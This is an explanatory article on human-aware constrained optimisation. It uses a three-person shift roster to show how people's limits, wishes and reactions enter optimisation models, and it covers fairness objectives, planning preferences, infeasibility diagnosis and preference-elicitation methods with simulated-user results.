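# Human-aware constrained optimisation: planning systems that account for human preferences and behaviour

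## How an optimisation model works and where people enter it

Human-aware constrained optimisation is the design of planning software that takes account of the people who must live with its plans or carry them out. Such software draws up staff rosters, delivery routes, school timetables and task plans for robots. In constrained optimisation, a program picks the plan with the best score from a very large set of possible plans, considering only those that obey certain rules. "Human-aware" refers to facts about people that the rules and scores should reflect but often do not. For example, a nurse may have no childcare on a Tuesday night, or a driver may ignore a route he does not trust. Researchers in several fields disagree about how software should obtain these facts.

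### A roster for three people

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chen have to cover an early, a late and a night shift, one person to a shift. Each has given every shift a dissatisfaction score, where 0 means no complaint and higher scores mean more dissatisfaction. Ana scores the early, late and night shifts 2, 1 and 8, Ben scores them 4, 5 and 6, and Chen scores them 0, 1 and 5.

The decision variables in an optimisation model are the quantities that the software may choose. The roster has nine, one for each pairing of a person with a shift, and each is 1 if that person works that shift and 0 if not. Hard constraints are rules that every accepted plan must satisfy. In the roster, the three variables for each person must add up to 1, and so must the three for each shift. The objective is the score that the software makes as low or as high as it can. Here it is the sum of the nine variables, each multiplied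 by its dissatisfaction score, and lower is better. Nine variables that can each be 0 or 1 allow 512 settings, but only six satisfy all the hard constraints, and these are called the feasible plans.

| Ana | Ben | Chen | Total score | Worst individual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| early | late | night | 12 | 5 |
| early | night | late | 9 | 6 |
| late | early | night | 10 | 5 |
| late | night | early | **7** | 6 |
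| night | early | late | 13 | 8 |
| night | late | early | 13 | 8 |

The lowest total is 7, with Ana on the late shift, Ben on the night shift and Chen on the early shift. A manager who cared most about the unhappiest person would use the last column instead and put Chen on nights, which keeps the worst individual score to 5, the lowest possible. The arithmetic doesn't determine which objective to use, so someone has to choose one, and also decide whether a point of Ana's dissatisfaction should count the same as a point of Ben's, as adding the scores assumes.

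The solver is the program that searches for the best feasible plan. With six plans it could simply list them all, but ten people and ten shifts already allow 3,628,800 plans, so solvers use methods that discard many plans at once. One common method is branch and bound. On the roster, the solver starts by putting Ana on the late shift, which leaves two possible plans, with total scores of 10 and 7. It keeps the lower score, 7. It then tries Ana on nights, where her own score of 8 is already worse than 7, so it discards both plans that begin this way. With Ana on the early shift, her score is 2. The lowest remaining scores are 5 for Ben and 1 for Chen, so the total would be at least 8 even if both could take the same shift, and the solver discards these two plans as well. It has now proved that 7 is the minimum after adding up only two of the six complete plans. Some real problems are too large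 even for this method, and modellers then use heuristics, which quickly find a good plan without proving that it is the best.

### Limits, wishes and reactions

People enter this model at more than one point, and a modeller may need to know their limits, wishes and reactions. Limits are what people cannot or must not do. For example, Ben may have a small child and no childcare at night, or labour law may forbid Chen from working an early shift straight after a night shift. Wishes are what people would prefer, and the dissatisfaction scores record them. Reactions are what people will do once they see the plan. They may turn up as asked, swap shifts, call in sick, or get a manager to override the roster.

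Researchers have studied limits and wishes the longest. Rossi, Venable and Walsh (2008), in *Preferences in constraint satisfaction and optimization*, describe constraints as restrictions that every feasible scenario must satisfy, and preferences as desires, degrees of satisfaction or costs that make some scenarios better than others. In their example of a university timetable, a teacher may wish to avoid teaching on Fridays, but the rule that he cannot take two classes at the same hour is a limit. They point out that if a modeller writes all the wishes as hard constraints, there may easily be no feasible timetable. The roster has the same problem. Ben and Chen both like the early shift best, so a rule that everybody gets their favourite leaves no feasible plan. Modellers therefore often write wishes as soft constraints, which a plan may break at a stated penalty.

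Limits and preferences are hard to tell apart in ordinary speech. If Ben says "I can't do nights", he might have a childcare problem or strongly dislike the shift. His score of 6 already accounts for a dislike, so the best plan still puts him on nights. If he is stating a limit, the model must rule out both plans that give him the night shift. The lowest total then rises from 7 to 10, and Chen works nights.

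People's reactions to a plan do not fit into either the constraints or the objective. Suppose Ben has no childcare problem, accepts the roster, and then stays at home for one night shift in three. The roster breaks no hard constraint and its total is still 7, but on those nights nobody covers the shift. The modeller cannot enter Ben's absences beforehand as a fixed fact, like the number of shifts, because they happen only under plans that put him on nights. The modeller needs a prediction for each plan that the solver might consider, and the usual list of inputs has no obvious place for one. *LAPPI* (Kuroki, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system that helps people set up problems such as trip planning, lists what a user has to define before a solver can start: the candidate items, the preference scores and the constraints. These inputs cover people's wishes and limits, but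 not their reactions to a plan.

### What "optimal" means

When a solver returns the plan with a total of 7, it has proved only that the plan is optimal for the model, which may leave out facts about Ana, Ben and Chen. Ackoff and Sasieni (1968) wrote in *Fundamentals of Operations Research* that an optimal solution is the best one for the problem as the model describes it, and that no model describes its problem exactly. If the model was good, they still expected its solution to come close to the real optimum, and in any event to be considerably better than whatever it replaced. The solver cannot check whether the model is good. If Ben has a child at home and nobody entered that fact, a faster computer or a cleverer algorithm will still return Ana late, Ben night, Chen early.

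In *The Diet Problem*, George Dantzig (1990) recalled that his doctor put him on a diet in the early 1950s and he decided to let a computer choose the food. Dantzig had invented the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving linear programs (models in which the objective and the constraints are sums of variables multiplied by fixed numbers). A colleague thought he was crazy, because they solved models for other people to follow, not for themselves. The model had data on more than 500 foods and a limit of 1,500 calories a day. Its objective was to make him feel as full as possible, which he measured by the weight of each food minus the weight of the water in it.

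Dantzig's first optimal diet included 500 gallons of vinegar. His data source listed vinegar as a weak acid with no water content, so the model rated it as very filling. He removed it and solved again, and the next menu included 200 bouillon cubes a day. He tried four in a cup of hot water and had to spit it out. When he asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt, the doctor said that most people had enough sense not to eat too much. Dantzig capped the cubes at three a day. The next solution included two pounds of bran and, once he had capped the bran, two pounds of molasses. His wife Anne then took the few good ideas from the menus and put him on a diet she devised herself, and he lost 22 pounds.

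The vinegar resulted from a mistake in the data. The salt is more instructive because its limit was so well known that nobody had written it down. In both cases the solver had solved the model correctly, and a person had to look at the menu to see what was wrong.

Professional modellers describe much the same experience. *It Was a Magical Box* (Lawless, Schoeffer and Udell, 2025) reports interviews with 15 people who build optimisation models for work or research, in fields from healthcare to defence. A transportation analyst with more than a decade of experience said that, from the customer's point of view, "99% of the time, something was not included in the model". The percentage is a figure of speech, and the sample is small and came partly through personal contacts, but other interviewees described similar trouble. Clients' first descriptions were vague or contradictory, and knowledge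 of the problem was scattered among managers, engineers and end users, some of them hard to reach. Missing requirements often emerged when the modeller showed somebody a candidate plan.

CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, which covers the EU-funded CHAT-Opt project up to May 2024, starts from the same complaint, that the solutions of the best constraint solvers often fail to match what domain experts expect. The project's researchers list staff rosters among the applications, and they want the field to aim for the "desired" solution instead of the optimal one. That aim doesn't specify how to find out what people desire.

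### Where the field comes from

The oldest of several traditions behind the subject is operations research, the use of scientific methods to decide how organisations should run. According to *Changing the Future of Operations Research*, it became a recognised activity between 1940 and 1945 under the pressure of war. Dantzig formulated linear programming soon after, while looking for a way to mechanise the planning of the US Air Force in 1946–47. The first large test of the simplex method, in the autumn of 1947, was to find the cheapest adequate diet. The problem had 9 equations and 77 unknowns, and solving it took nine clerks with desk calculators about 120 man-days. The resulting diet cost $39.69 a year, 24 cents less than one the economist George Stigler had worked out by a shortcut of his own.

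Some people within operations research also doubted the worth of such answers. In *The Future of Operational Research is Past*, Ackoff (1979) argued that the field's concept and practice of optimisation and its pursuit of objectivity were deficient, and that only a comprehensive rethinking would help. A branch called behavioural operations research now draws on psychology and economics to study how people interpret and use the results. Lawless and colleagues note that it has produced much less research on the people who build the models.

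Constraint programming developed closer to computer science and artificial intelligence. As Rossi and colleagues describe it, the user states the constraints and a general-purpose solver deals with them. Robotics contributed through automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that works out sequences of actions. A robot that shares a task with a person may understand the task differently, and its plan may then look wrong to the person or demand something unrealistic of them. Work on this mismatch is called *human-aware planning*. One response is model reconciliation, which means explaining a plan by correcting the observer's understanding of the task until the plan makes sense. *Human-Aware Planning Revisited* places model reconciliation at the core of how such a robot explains itself.

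Eugene Freuder, a constraint programming researcher at University College Cork, called for "human-aware constraint reasoning". In 1997 he had set his field a goal that he called its Holy Grail, in which the user simply states the problem and the computer solves it. *Explaining Ourselves* (Freuder, 2017) returned to that goal and divided the work into two halves. "Me" covers everything that helps people explain their problem to the computer, whether in plain language, by giving examples, or by rejecting a suggestion and saying why. "My AI" covers the computer's explanations of why it chose one plan over another and which requirement to relax if no plan satisfies them all. Ideally, the user revises the problem after each answer until satisfied. To show how little attention this work had received, Freuder searched more than two decades of papers from the field's main conference and found about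 one every two years with "explanation" in its title. The measure is crude, as he acknowledged, but the number is low enough to support his point.

Freuder's roadmap has twenty items. Several are about reducing the user's effort or learning constraints from data and from watching experts. Others concern groups of users who may cooperate or compete, needs that change over time, and outside rules such as laws and contracts. He also wanted ways to measure how complete a model the computer has acquired is, which is the closest the list comes to a way of catching a missing fact like Ben's child. No item covers whether people will carry out the plan, so the agenda needs to draw on neighbouring fields for how people react.

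Much of the work of automating the constraint programmer's side of the conversation with a domain expert is still open. Freuder (2024) argued in *Conversational Modeling for Constraint Satisfaction* that the time was ripe for this automation. Two years later, he still called conversational constraint satisfaction the "final frontier" in a reply to Guns's (2026) mailing-list post, *joining forces on natural language formulations and evaluations*.

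There are four main views on where the missing facts about Ana, Ben and Chen should come from, or how the software should use them. The first is to ask the three of them well-chosen questions before solving anything. The second is to infer from past rosters what the people who drew them up cared about. The third is to let people steer the search themselves, changing the goals or the rules after each plan they see. The fourth is to have the software predict how people will respond, for instance how often Ben will turn up for a night shift. These views can be combined. Human-O's *Personalized Optimization with Human Feedback*, a research project that runs until the end of 2027, aims both to learn people's costs and constraints and to give people an active part in the optimisation. The views differ on four questions: whether people know what they want before they see a plan, whether they should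 be able to override it, whether a language model can turn an ordinary request into the right constraints, and what happens when the model of people is wrong.

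## Writing people's limits and wishes into the model

A modeller who knows what Ana, Ben and Chen can do and would like to do must still turn it into variables, constraints and an objective. The notation is the same whether the facts came from a questionnaire, last year's rosters or a manager's corrections to a draft. Most of the work is simple arithmetic, but how the modeller writes down a wish also determines how one person's complaint counts against another's.

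### Penalties for broken wishes

Suppose Chen worked the late shift yesterday, and a rest rule forbids anyone to start early after a late shift. As a hard constraint, the rule fixes the variable for Chen on the early shift at 0. That removes two of the six feasible plans, including the one that totals 7. The best remaining plan puts Ana on early, Ben on nights and Chen on late, for a total of 9. Ana and Chen each account for one of the two extra points.

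As a soft constraint, the rule leaves all six plans available and its penalty joins the objective, whose general form is:

minimise Σ cᵢₛ xᵢₛ + Σ wₖ vₖ

Here xᵢₛ is the decision variable for person i on shift s, and cᵢₛ is the matching dissatisfaction score. For each wish k, vₖ is 1 if the plan breaks the wish and 0 if not, and wₖ is the penalty weight. If the rest rule is the only wish, the objective is 7 + w for the plan with Chen on early, which breaks the rule, and 9 for the best plan that keeps it. The solver breaks the rule if w is below 2 and keeps it if w is above 2.

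The threshold of 2 has nothing to do with how tired Chen is. It comes from the other scores, and it moves when they do. If Ana scored the early shift 5 instead of 2, the cheapest plan that keeps the rule would total 10, and a penalty of 2.5, which used to protect Chen's rest, would no longer be enough. A penalty is a price that the solver will pay when the alternatives cost more, so a rule that the law imposes belongs among the hard constraints. (Whether a rest rule actually prevents fatigue is another matter.)

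### Strict priority

A modeller who never wants dissatisfaction points to outweigh rest can rank the two objectives. The solver first minimises the number of broken rest rules, then picks the plan with the lowest total among those that achieve that minimum. On the roster, this gives the plan with a total of 9, as the hard constraint did. On a day when every possible plan breaks a rest rule, the hard constraint leaves no feasible plan, but the ranking still produces a roster with as few violations as possible.

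A large enough weight has the same effect. The totals on the roster run from 7 to 13, so any penalty above 6 puts the rule first. On larger problems the modeller may not know the range. Alfonso Gerevini and Derek Long met this difficulty when they added preferences to PDDL, the standard language for describing tasks to automated planners. In their paper for ICAPS's *Workshop on Preferences and Soft Constraints in Planning* (2006), they note that a constraint can take priority over fuel or duration only if its weight exceeds any possible consumption, which may be impossible to determine. For duration they offered a way round the problem, which is to minimise

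V + (1 − 1/T)

where V is 1 if the plan breaks the constraint and 0 if not, and T is the plan's duration. As long as T is at least 1, the part in brackets stays between 0 and 1. It can never outweigh a violation, so it only decides between plans that are equal on the constraint.

A model can also give some people priority over others. If the order of seniority is Ana, Ben, Chen, then Ana gets the late shift, Ben the early shift and Chen nights, for a total of 10. If the order is Ben, Chen, Ana, then Ana works nights and the total is 13. This method needs only each person's ranking of the shifts, so it never compares one person's scores with another's. But the last person gets whatever shift is left, and one point for the most senior person outweighs any number of points for everyone below.

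### Protecting the worst-off person

To protect whoever is unhappiest, the modeller adds one variable, z, and asks the solver to

minimise z, subject to z ≥ Σₛ cᵢₛ xᵢₛ for every person i

The constraints force z to be at least as high as each individual score, so minimising z gives the lowest achievable worst score. On the roster, both plans with Chen on nights reach that minimum of 5. Their totals are 10 and 12, but this objective ranks them equally. Rossi and colleagues call this the "drowning effect", because the worst level of satisfaction drowns all the others. *Pessimistic Evaluation* (2024) gives a small example with two options. The first gives three people benefits of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and the second gives them 1, 0.8 and 0.1. A worst-case rule ranks the two equally, although the second person does better under the first option and nobody does worse.

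The usual fix is the leximin order, which *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization* (2024) defines precisely. The modeller sorts each plan's scores from worst to best and prefers the plan with the lower score at the first position where they differ. The two tied plans have sorted scores of 5, 4, 1 and 5, 5, 2, so the first is preferred, and the roster becomes Ana late, Ben early, Chen night. Compared with the plan that has the lowest total, this one cuts the worst score from 6 to 5 but raises the total from 7 to 10, because Ben's score falls by two while Chen's rises by five.

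That exchange can get much worse when one person is very expensive to help, perhaps because of an incurable disease. In an example from Chen and Hooker (2021), *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model*, people share a fixed budget, and the worst-off rule spends nearly all of it on that person, which brings everyone else down to the same low level. If the modeller caps what that person may receive, the rule no longer requires the rest of the money to be distributed at all. Leximin does require this, but without a cap it still makes everyone else much worse off for the sake of equality.

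An obvious compromise is to minimise (1 − λ) × total + λ × worst score, with λ between 0 and 1. On the roster, Ben works nights if λ is below 0.75 and Chen does if it is above. The manager can't tell from anything about the three people whether 0.7 or 0.8 is right, and the researchers Chen and Hooker criticise such mixtures in general for the same reason. They also describe methods that use a threshold, Δ, in place of λ. In one of these, people whose benefit is within Δ of the lowest count as disadvantaged enough to get extra priority. A manager would find Δ easier to defend to staff because it is in the same units as the scores, but setting it still takes judgement.

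### What a point is worth

All of these objectives except the seniority order compare people's scores, but in different ways. A total depends on the size of each person's points. If Ben used a scale three times as long, his scores would be 12, 15 and 18, and the lowest total would now put him on the early shift and Chen on nights, although nobody's feelings had changed.

The worst-off rule, leximin, works only if score levels are comparable between people. Suppose Chen adds 5 points to every shift, giving 5, 6 and 10. Every plan's total rises by 5, so the same plan still has the lowest total, but the leximin choice changes from Chen on nights to Ben on nights. Leximin doesn't require the gaps between scores to be meaningful, however. If the manager cubed every score, the scores would keep their order and the leximin choice would stay the same, but the plan with the lowest total would change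 from Ben on nights to Chen on nights.

In *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Blackorby and Bossert (2004) build on Kenneth Arrow's work on collective choice to survey which rankings of outcomes are possible. If no comparison between people is allowed, no general ranking can both treat people alike, whatever their names, and always prefer an outcome that is better for everybody. Seniority escapes this result because it does not treat people alike. If both levels and differences of well-being are comparable and there are at least three people, a few further conditions leave only the leximin order and rankings that follow the total. One of these conditions is that people unaffected by a change should have no influence on how it is ranked. The mixture with λ fails that condition, since an unaffected person may be the worst-off one. The theorem helps explain why modellers keep returning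 to the same two objectives, although a manager who finds the condition too strict can reasonably reject it.

Envy-freeness is a weaker test of fairness that, as *Harm Ratio* points out, never compares one person's scores with another's. A plan is envy-free if nobody would rather have what somebody else got. The test is little help with a single day's roster, because anyone who doesn't get their favourite shift envies the person who did. Ben and Chen both like the early shift best, so no plan passes. The test could be more useful over a month of rotating shifts.

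Some economists think a common unit exists. In *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) take up Francis Edgeworth's 1881 suggestion to measure everyone's gains and losses in just noticeable differences, the smallest changes a person can detect. They argue that data on consumers' choices are enough to calibrate such a unit. That would answer the complaint that weights have no natural unit, at least in theory. But it would presumably give more weight to people who notice finer differences, and a manager may not think Ben deserves better shifts because he is more discerning. For most rosters, the weights will come from asking people or from somebody's judgement.

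### Wishes that depend on other decisions

So far each score belongs to a single shift, and the objective adds the scores up. This fails when the value of one shift depends on another. Suppose Ben generally prefers early shifts to nights, but after a night on Monday he would rather work another night on Tuesday than change his sleep schedule for an early shift. Separate scores cannot express this, because Tuesday's early and night shifts keep the same scores whatever Ben works on Monday.

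The modeller can add a variable that is 1 only if Ben works both Monday night and Tuesday early, and give it its own penalty. But scoring every combination this way is difficult because there are so many. With three shifts a day, one person's week needs 21 single scores but contains 189 pairs of shifts on different days, not counting runs of three. In practice, modellers include only the few combinations they know to be important, and the solver adds no extra penalty for the others.

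Conditional preference networks, or CP-nets, record such wishes without any scores. Rossi and colleagues explain them with a dinner where somebody prefers white wine with fish and red with meat. In Ben's case the network has one node for Monday's shift and one for Tuesday's, with an arrow from Monday to Tuesday because the first affects his preference about the second. Each node has a small table:

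| Decision | Situation | Ben prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | any | early to night |
| Tuesday | early on Monday | early to night |
| Tuesday | night on Monday | night to early |

Each row compares two plans that are the same in every other respect. To find Ben's favourite plan, the software follows the arrow, picking early for Monday and then early for Tuesday. To compare other plans, it has to link them through single changes. In the first row, Ben prefers early then night to two nights, and in the third, he prefers two nights to night then early. He therefore prefers early then night to night then early, although he never compared those two directly.

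The chain is short with two decisions, but with more it can become very long. According to Rossi and colleagues, finding the best plan in a network without loops takes time proportional to the network's size, while comparing two plans is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every case. With soft constraints, it is easy to compare two plans by adding up their penalties, but hard to find the best one.

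Hard constraints add to the difficulty. If Ben has to cover Monday night, his favourite plan is infeasible and the software may have to compare the remaining plans. It can approximate the network with soft constraints, which keep every preference the network implies but also rank plans that the network leaves unranked. Ben's table is easy to fill in because it doesn't record how strongly he feels, but this also makes it of little use when the manager has to weigh his wishes against Ana's.

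### Wishes about the course of a plan

With a robot's task plan or a tour, people may care about what happens along the way as well as how it ends. Gerevini and Long's extension of PDDL, called PDDL3, has operators for this purpose. The most important are *always*, *sometime*, *at-most-once* and *within*, which sets a deadline. One of the examples in their ICAPS paper is about a group tour:

```
(forall (?x - tourist)
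  (preference VisitParis
    (sometime (at ?x Paris))))
```

This states a separate preference for each tourist to be in Paris at some point in the plan. The plan's score can then include the number of violations multiplied by a weight. If five tourists miss Paris, there are five violations. If the modeller swaps the first two lines, the preference covers the whole group, and there is one violation whether one tourist misses Paris or all of them do.

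The first version of the language also recorded only whether a plan satisfied a preference, so a truck that misses a deadline by a minute incurs the same penalty as one that misses it by a day. Gerevini and Long left degrees of violation and conditional preferences to later versions. They also set the weights by hand. In one test problem, about trucks that buy goods at several markets, the penalties range from 1 to 13. The two highest are for upsetting the balance between certain goods, which the problem's designers considered very important.

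*Specifying and computing preferred plans* (Bienvenu, Fritz and McIlraith, 2011) presents a language for expressing preferences about a whole plan, including conditional ones. In its example, Claire is tired and wants dinner. She rates her options by distance from the ideal, with takeaway at 0, cooking without leaving the house at 0.2, a restaurant at 0.7, and cooking that requires a trip to the shops at 0.9. Cooking is either her second choice or her last, depending on whether she needs to go shopping, and a single score for "cook" could not capture this difference. She can also make a preference conditional, for example by asking to stay in and cook if she already has the ingredients for something she knows how to make. The language can combine several preferences by strict priority, the leximin order or the sum, and choosing among these is no easier here than on the roster.

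A household robot has to fit around people whose activities it does not control. *Grandpa Hates Robots* (Köckemann, Pecora and Karlsson, 2014) handles this with rules called interaction constraints, each with a condition and a list of ways to satisfy the constraint. The title example applies when a resident who dislikes robots is busy in a room and a robot might be there at the same time. The planner can send the robot after the resident has finished, have it leave before the resident starts, or let the two overlap and add a "social cost" of 5 to the plan. The total social cost of the plan in this example may not exceed 100. Other rules do not allow overlap at any social cost, such as the rule that no robot may enter an occupied bathroom.

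The planner first works out a sequence of robot actions as if nobody lived in the house. It then finds every interaction constraint that applies to this draft and tries the options for satisfying them in turn. If no combination works, it finds the shortest opening part of the plan that causes a conflict, rules that part out and searches again. When it is uncertain what a resident will be doing, such as whether Mother will be reading or working in the study, the planner satisfies the rules for both activities.

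Köckemann and colleagues tested the method on simulated households of 5, 7 and 12 people, with four robots, up to 30 tasks and randomly generated daily schedules. An early version was slow, but checking the fixed facts once at the start, instead of on every attempt, cut the average number of conditions tested from about 3,700 to about 700 in the five-person household with the most tasks and the full set of rules. With one exception, the planner solved every problem within the 30-minute limit. This is good evidence that the rules are practical to compute with, but because the households were simulated, the experiments could not show whether 5 was the right social cost for disturbing the grandfather. The planner also treats 100 as a cap on social cost and doesn't try to reduce the cost further, so a plan with a cost of 95 is as acceptable as one with a cost of 5.

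### When the requirements cannot all be met

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chen all refuse to work nights, and the manager enters the refusals as hard constraints. No plan is feasible, because somebody has to cover the night shift. To show the manager what to change, it is more useful to report a minimal conflict than just "infeasible". A minimal conflict is a set of requirements that cannot all be met, although any smaller part of it can. The three refusals form one, because if only two people refuse, the third can work the night. Dropping any one refusal therefore makes a plan feasible, with a best total of 7 if Ben works the night, 10 if Chen does, and 13 if Ana does.

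The counterpart of a minimal conflict is a minimal correction set. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a set of goals whose removal makes the planning problem solvable, when removing only some of them would not. In the paper's example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match. Dinner and the match clash in the evening, so those two goals form the only minimal conflict. There are two minimal correction sets, one containing dinner and the other containing the match.

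With more than one conflict, the corrections are harder to see. Suppose Ben and Chen both insist on the early shift, and Ana and Chen both refuse nights. The two claims to the early shift are one minimal conflict. The other consists of Ben's claim and the two refusals, because if Ben works early, nobody is left for the night. A correction has to remove at least one requirement from every minimal conflict, and there are three minimal ways to do so:

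| Requirements to drop | Resulting plan | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Ben's claim to the early shift | Ana late, Ben night, Chen early | 7 |
| Chen's claim to the early shift and Ana's refusal of nights | Ana night, Ben early, Chen late | 13 |
| Chen's claim to the early shift and Chen's refusal of nights | Ana late, Ben early, Chen night | 10 |

The minimal correction sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal conflicts. Each includes at least one requirement from every conflict, and removing any member would leave some conflict without one. A minimal set need not have the fewest members. The second and third rows each drop two requirements where the first drops one, but neither would work if it dropped only one of its two.

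Soft constraints make this choice automatically. If the manager gives each of the four requirements a penalty and minimises only the sum of the penalties, the solver drops the correction set with the lowest total penalty. With equal penalties, it drops Ben's claim, because that one requirement appears in both conflicts. Ben then gets the night shift, even if he claimed the early shift because he has no childcare later in the day.

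A list of corrections would instead let the manager see that Ben's claim might be dropped and ask him about it. On large problems the list may be too long to read, because the number of conflicts and corrections can grow exponentially with the number of requirements. Fouilhé and colleagues therefore let users ask about particular goals, such as how to find time for dinner, and tested the answers on people with no training in planning.

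## Ask people what they want, then optimise

A manager who can't say whether the worst-off person should get a weight of 0.7 or 0.8 can usually look at two finished rosters and say which she prefers. Preference elicitation, which means finding out what someone prefers by asking them questions, relies on this ability. Its supporters argue that a few well-chosen comparisons between concrete plans give the solver enough information to choose a plan. The answers only have to identify the best plan, which they can do without determining the exact weights.

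*An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (2026) reviews methods for problems with several objectives. It leaves out those that require people to state their preferences directly, because people find this difficult. In most of the methods it covers, people compare two solutions or pick the best of a set.

### One question about the roster

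On the day when the rest rule keeps Chen off the early shift, four plans are feasible. Suppose the manager judges them by the earlier mixture, (1 − w) × total + w × worst score, where w is her weight on the worst-off person (previously written λ). She has never thought about w, so the software must allow for any value from 0 to 1. A plan's regret is the gap between its score and the lowest score that any plan achieves at the same w. Regret is always largest at w = 0 or w = 1, so the software need only check those two values.

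| Ana | Ben | Chen | Score | Regret at w = 0 | Regret at w = 1 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| early | night | late | 9 − 3w | 0 | 1 | **1** |
| late | early | night | 10 − 5w | 1 | 0 | **1** |
| early | late | night | 12 − 7w | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| night | early | late | 13 − 5w | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Minimax regret means choosing the plan with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best plan, given what is still unknown about the person's preferences. Here that shortfall is 1 for both the plan with Ben on nights and the plan with Ana late, Ben early and Chen on nights. The other two plans can be ignored because neither scores lower than both of these at any value of w.

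The software therefore shows the manager the two tied plans and asks which she prefers. If she picks the one with Ben on nights, then 9 − 3w is at most 10 − 5w, so w is at most 0.5. That plan has the lowest score for every remaining weight, whether 0.1 or 0.4, so its maximum regret drops to 0. If she picks the other plan, w is at least 0.5 and that plan is best. Either way, the software doesn't need to ask again, because knowing w more precisely wouldn't change the roster.

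Most problems have more than one unknown weight. A linear utility describes a plan y by a list of features φ₁(y), φ₂(y) and so on, such as the length of a route, its fuel use or the number of nights Ben works. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

u(y) = Σ wᵢ φᵢ(y)

Higher utility is better, so an unwelcome feature has a negative weight. If somebody prefers plan y⁺ to plan y⁻, the software concludes that u(y⁺) ≥ u(y⁻). The weights that agree with every answer so far form a set W, and the maximum regret of a plan y is

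MR(y) = max [u(y′) − u(y)], over all weights in W and all feasible plans y′

The formulas are the same whether the manager answers for the whole team or Ben answers for himself. Either way, somebody has to choose the features before the first question. No number of comparisons between totals and worst scores would reveal that Ben has a child at home. The method also assumes that the manager already has a preference before the questions begin, which is disputed.

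### Three ways to use an answer

In polyhedral methods, each answer removes part of W. The weights that satisfy u(y⁺) ≥ u(y⁻) lie on one side of a flat boundary, so after several answers W is a polyhedron, a region with flat sides. The software picks two plans whose boundary runs through this region, asks the person to choose between them, and discards the weights that contradict the answer. It stops when the same plan is best for all the remaining weights. With a single weight, ten questions that each halve the range leave less than a thousandth of it.

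*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) found that a method of this kind works well in practice, although nobody can guarantee how many questions it will need. The paper combines it with a second algorithm that provably converges on the user's weights, and the combination did better than either alone.

Polyhedral methods can't recover from a wrong answer. If the manager's true weight is 0.4 and she clicks on the wrong roster, the software discards every weight below 0.5, including hers. Later correct answers can't restore it, and they may contradict the mistake and leave no weights at all. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility* (2026) explicitly assumes that the person has one true utility function and that nobody makes an error in giving or recording an answer. Defresne, Mandi and Guns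 (2025) point out in *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization with Active Learning* that calculating minimax regret takes so much computation that people have to wait between questions, and that these methods can handle only a limited number of features.

Bayesian methods allow for wrong answers by giving every possible weight a probability. Suppose the software starts with even odds that w is above 0.5 and assumes that the manager answers correctly nine times in ten. If she picks the plan that suits a high w, the probability that w is above 0.5 rises to 90%. A second such answer raises it to almost 99%, while an opposite answer brings it back to 50%. This calculation assumes her mistakes are independent, which is doubtful if the software shows her the same two plans twice.

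Tracking probabilities over many weights takes much more computation than tracking them over one. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method* describes a variant from earlier research that needs less computation because it approximates the probabilities with normal distributions. Choosing the questions is also harder when answers can be wrong. Comparing two plans that the manager finds almost equally good would reveal her weight very precisely, but she is also most likely to answer wrongly when the plans are that close. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) therefore constructs informative comparisons that people can still answer with confidence.

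Many elicitation methods help somebody choose from an explicit list, such as the cars in a showroom. Nobody can list all the rosters for a large hospital, so in constructive preference elicitation the solver builds the plans to be compared. The Choice Perceptron, a method from 2018, begins with a guess at the weights and finds the best plan under that guess. It then looks for a second plan that also has a high estimated utility but whose features differ from the first plan's. The difference counts for most in the early questions. After the answer, the method updates the weights by

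w ← w + η [φ(y⁺) − φ(y⁻)]

where η sets the size of the step. If a dispatcher picks the longer route because it saves fuel, the penalty on fuel grows and the penalty on distance shrinks. A wrong answer moves the weights one step in the wrong direction, and later answers can move them back. The drawback is that the solver has to solve two hard problems for each question while the person waits.

### Tests on simulated users

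Defresne and colleagues wanted to keep this tolerance for errors but remove the wait. Their software generates 10,000 random plans before anyone answers a question. These plans may break some hard constraints, as long as a person can still make sense of them. For example, a round trip that skips too many stops is acceptable, but a route in disconnected pieces is not. On the routing problem, the software sorts the plans into five clusters with similar features.

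For each question, it picks two clusters at random and takes from each the plan with the highest value of

(1 − γ) μ(y) + γ σ(y)

The software keeps 25 estimates of the weights. Across these estimates, μ(y) is the average utility of plan y, and σ(y) measures how much that utility varies. For question t, γ is 1/t, so the software chooses the first question using only σ, and later questions increasingly compare plans with high average utility.

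To learn from the answers, the researchers use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that someone prefers y⁺ to y⁻ is

P = e^u(y⁺) / (e^u(y⁺) + e^u(y⁻))

If the two utilities are equal, the probability is one half, and it approaches 1 as the gap widens. Maximum-likelihood learning looks for the weights that make the person's answers as probable as possible. Each step is the Choice Perceptron's step multiplied by 1 − P, the probability that the model had given to the other answer. The weights therefore move only a tenth as far if the model had given the person's answer a probability of 90%, and nine tenths as far if it had given that answer 10%. After each new answer, the full version also refits the weights to all the answers so far.

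The researchers tried the method on two problems. One was configuring a PC from a set of components, taking price into account. The other was planning a round trip that could skip cities at a penalty, with five features: distance, duration, fuel use, the driver's familiarity with the roads, and the penalties. The software learned from 50 sets of cities, then planned routes for 10 new ones.

Each experiment had 20 simulated users with randomly drawn weights, and each user answered 100 questions. In the results below, regret is the gap in utility between the recommended plan and the user's true best plan, as a percentage of the best plan's utility. A user counts as satisfied if they are indifferent between the two plans. SetMargin is an older method that cannot handle the routing problem.

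| Problem | Method | Questions to get regret below 10% | Final regret | Satisfied users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC | SetMargin | 62 | 4.9% | 75% |
| PC | Choice Perceptron | 51 | 6.6% | 55% |
| PC | Defresne and colleagues | 50 | 2.2% | 80% |
| Route, 10 stops | Choice Perceptron | 66 | 2.7% | 75% |
| Route, 10 stops | Defresne and colleagues | 20 | 0.5% | 100% |

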